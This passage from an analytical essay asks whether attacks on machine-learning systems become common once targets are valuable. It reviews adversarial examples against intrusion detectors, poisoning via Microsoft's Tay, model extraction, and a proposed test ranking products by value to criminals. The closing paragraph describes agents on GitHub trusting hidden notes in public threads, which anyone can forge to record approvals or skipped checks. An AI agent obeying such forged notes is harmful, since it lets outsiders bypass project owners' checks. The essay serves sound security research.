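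More recent papers repeat the point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders can neither see such a model's internals nor freely test inputs on it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack that researchers built against a deployed detector, but concedes that a real adversary might try random changes instead. Both papers rely on earlier arguments about what attackers do, so they add little new evidence about 2025 and 2026. They also concern security software, whereas the research began with image classifiers.

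Whether adversarial examples count against the deployment claim depends on how broadly one describes the attack. Criminals did try to fool classifiers, but they seem not to have used the method researchers had developed, despite years of valuable targets. Greshake and colleagues knew of this history and cited Apruzzese's paper, but they expected injection to turn out differently because it is so much easier. It is easier, yet criminals still appear to use it little, so an easy method and a valuable target are not enough to make an attack common.

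Training-data poisoning means planting material in the data from which a model will learn. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris describe Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. The users were ordinary people looking for flaws, and they needed no machine-learning technique. Raff and colleagues also report that a 2022 survey of poisoning research identified no real-life examples. The survey covers only research published by then, so it doesn't rule out later examples.

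Model extraction means copying a model, usually by collecting its answers to many questions. Raff and colleagues note that a thief gains little by copying a model anyone could train on public data. Leading language models are much more attractive targets because they cost so much to build. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of such copying and suspected DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. If the suspicion was right, extraction fits the deployment claim better than adversarial examples do, but this example rests on one company's accusation against a rival.

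Lists of real incidents can make predicted attacks look more successful than they were. In their 2023 preprint, Raff and colleagues examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and found that some were attacks by academics with no malicious purpose. The threats academics study do not always match the practical risks, so in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the six most studied attacks with how people use AI in practice.

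These comparisons suggest that attackers adopt simple methods more readily than elaborate ones, regardless of what researchers predicted. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and using famous examples adds another selection bias. A better study would follow every attack on a list from a fixed date, such as OWASP's ten risks of August 2023, including attacks that have since been forgotten.

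### Judging value before the attack

If "valuable" only means whatever attackers have already chosen, nothing can refute the deployment claim, because any target they haven't attacked counts as not yet valuable. The claim is testable only if somebody estimates a target's value before any attack.

Raff and colleagues offer one way to do this from the defender's side. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and ask when a company should accept a less accurate model that resists attacks. If every error costs the same, the company should give up at most its normal accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is normally 95% accurate, with attacks making up 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

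The formula is useful for choosing a defence, but one of its inputs is the attack rate, which the deployment claim has to predict. It also measures the victim's loss, which can be very different from the attacker's gain. For example, deleting Nadia's files would harm her greatly but might earn the attacker nothing.

To estimate a product's value to criminals, a researcher could start with how many people use it, what it can reach on their behalf and how easily a stranger can get text into it. Criminals already buy and sell stolen passwords and access, so the researcher could also record what comparable data sells for, what an injection tool costs and what a phishing campaign earns. The rewards a maker publishes for bug reports would separately measure the product's value to security researchers. The researcher could then rank products by expected profit before anyone had attacked them. If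 later attacks didn't follow the ranking, or criminals left the top products alone for years, that would count against the claim.

The test also needs a deadline. The strong form of the claim has had about three and a half years to come true since ChatGPT's plugins reached paying subscribers. David C says SQL injection took more than ten years to go from public knowledge to its peak, and anyone who accepts that precedent cannot call the strong form wrong before 2033. A supporter who wants the claim to guide decisions now should name an earlier date.

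Nakibly and Babo describe a weakness that would suit such a test. Many projects on GitHub coordinate their own agents through hidden notes in public threads, and this use grew fivefold in four months. Anyone who can comment can imitate these notes, and 47 of them, in ten projects, record an approval or a skipped check. A researcher could rank those projects today by what their agents can publish or unlock. If the deployment claim is right, forged notes will appear in projects near the top of that ranking, and some will come from people who don't intend to report a bug.
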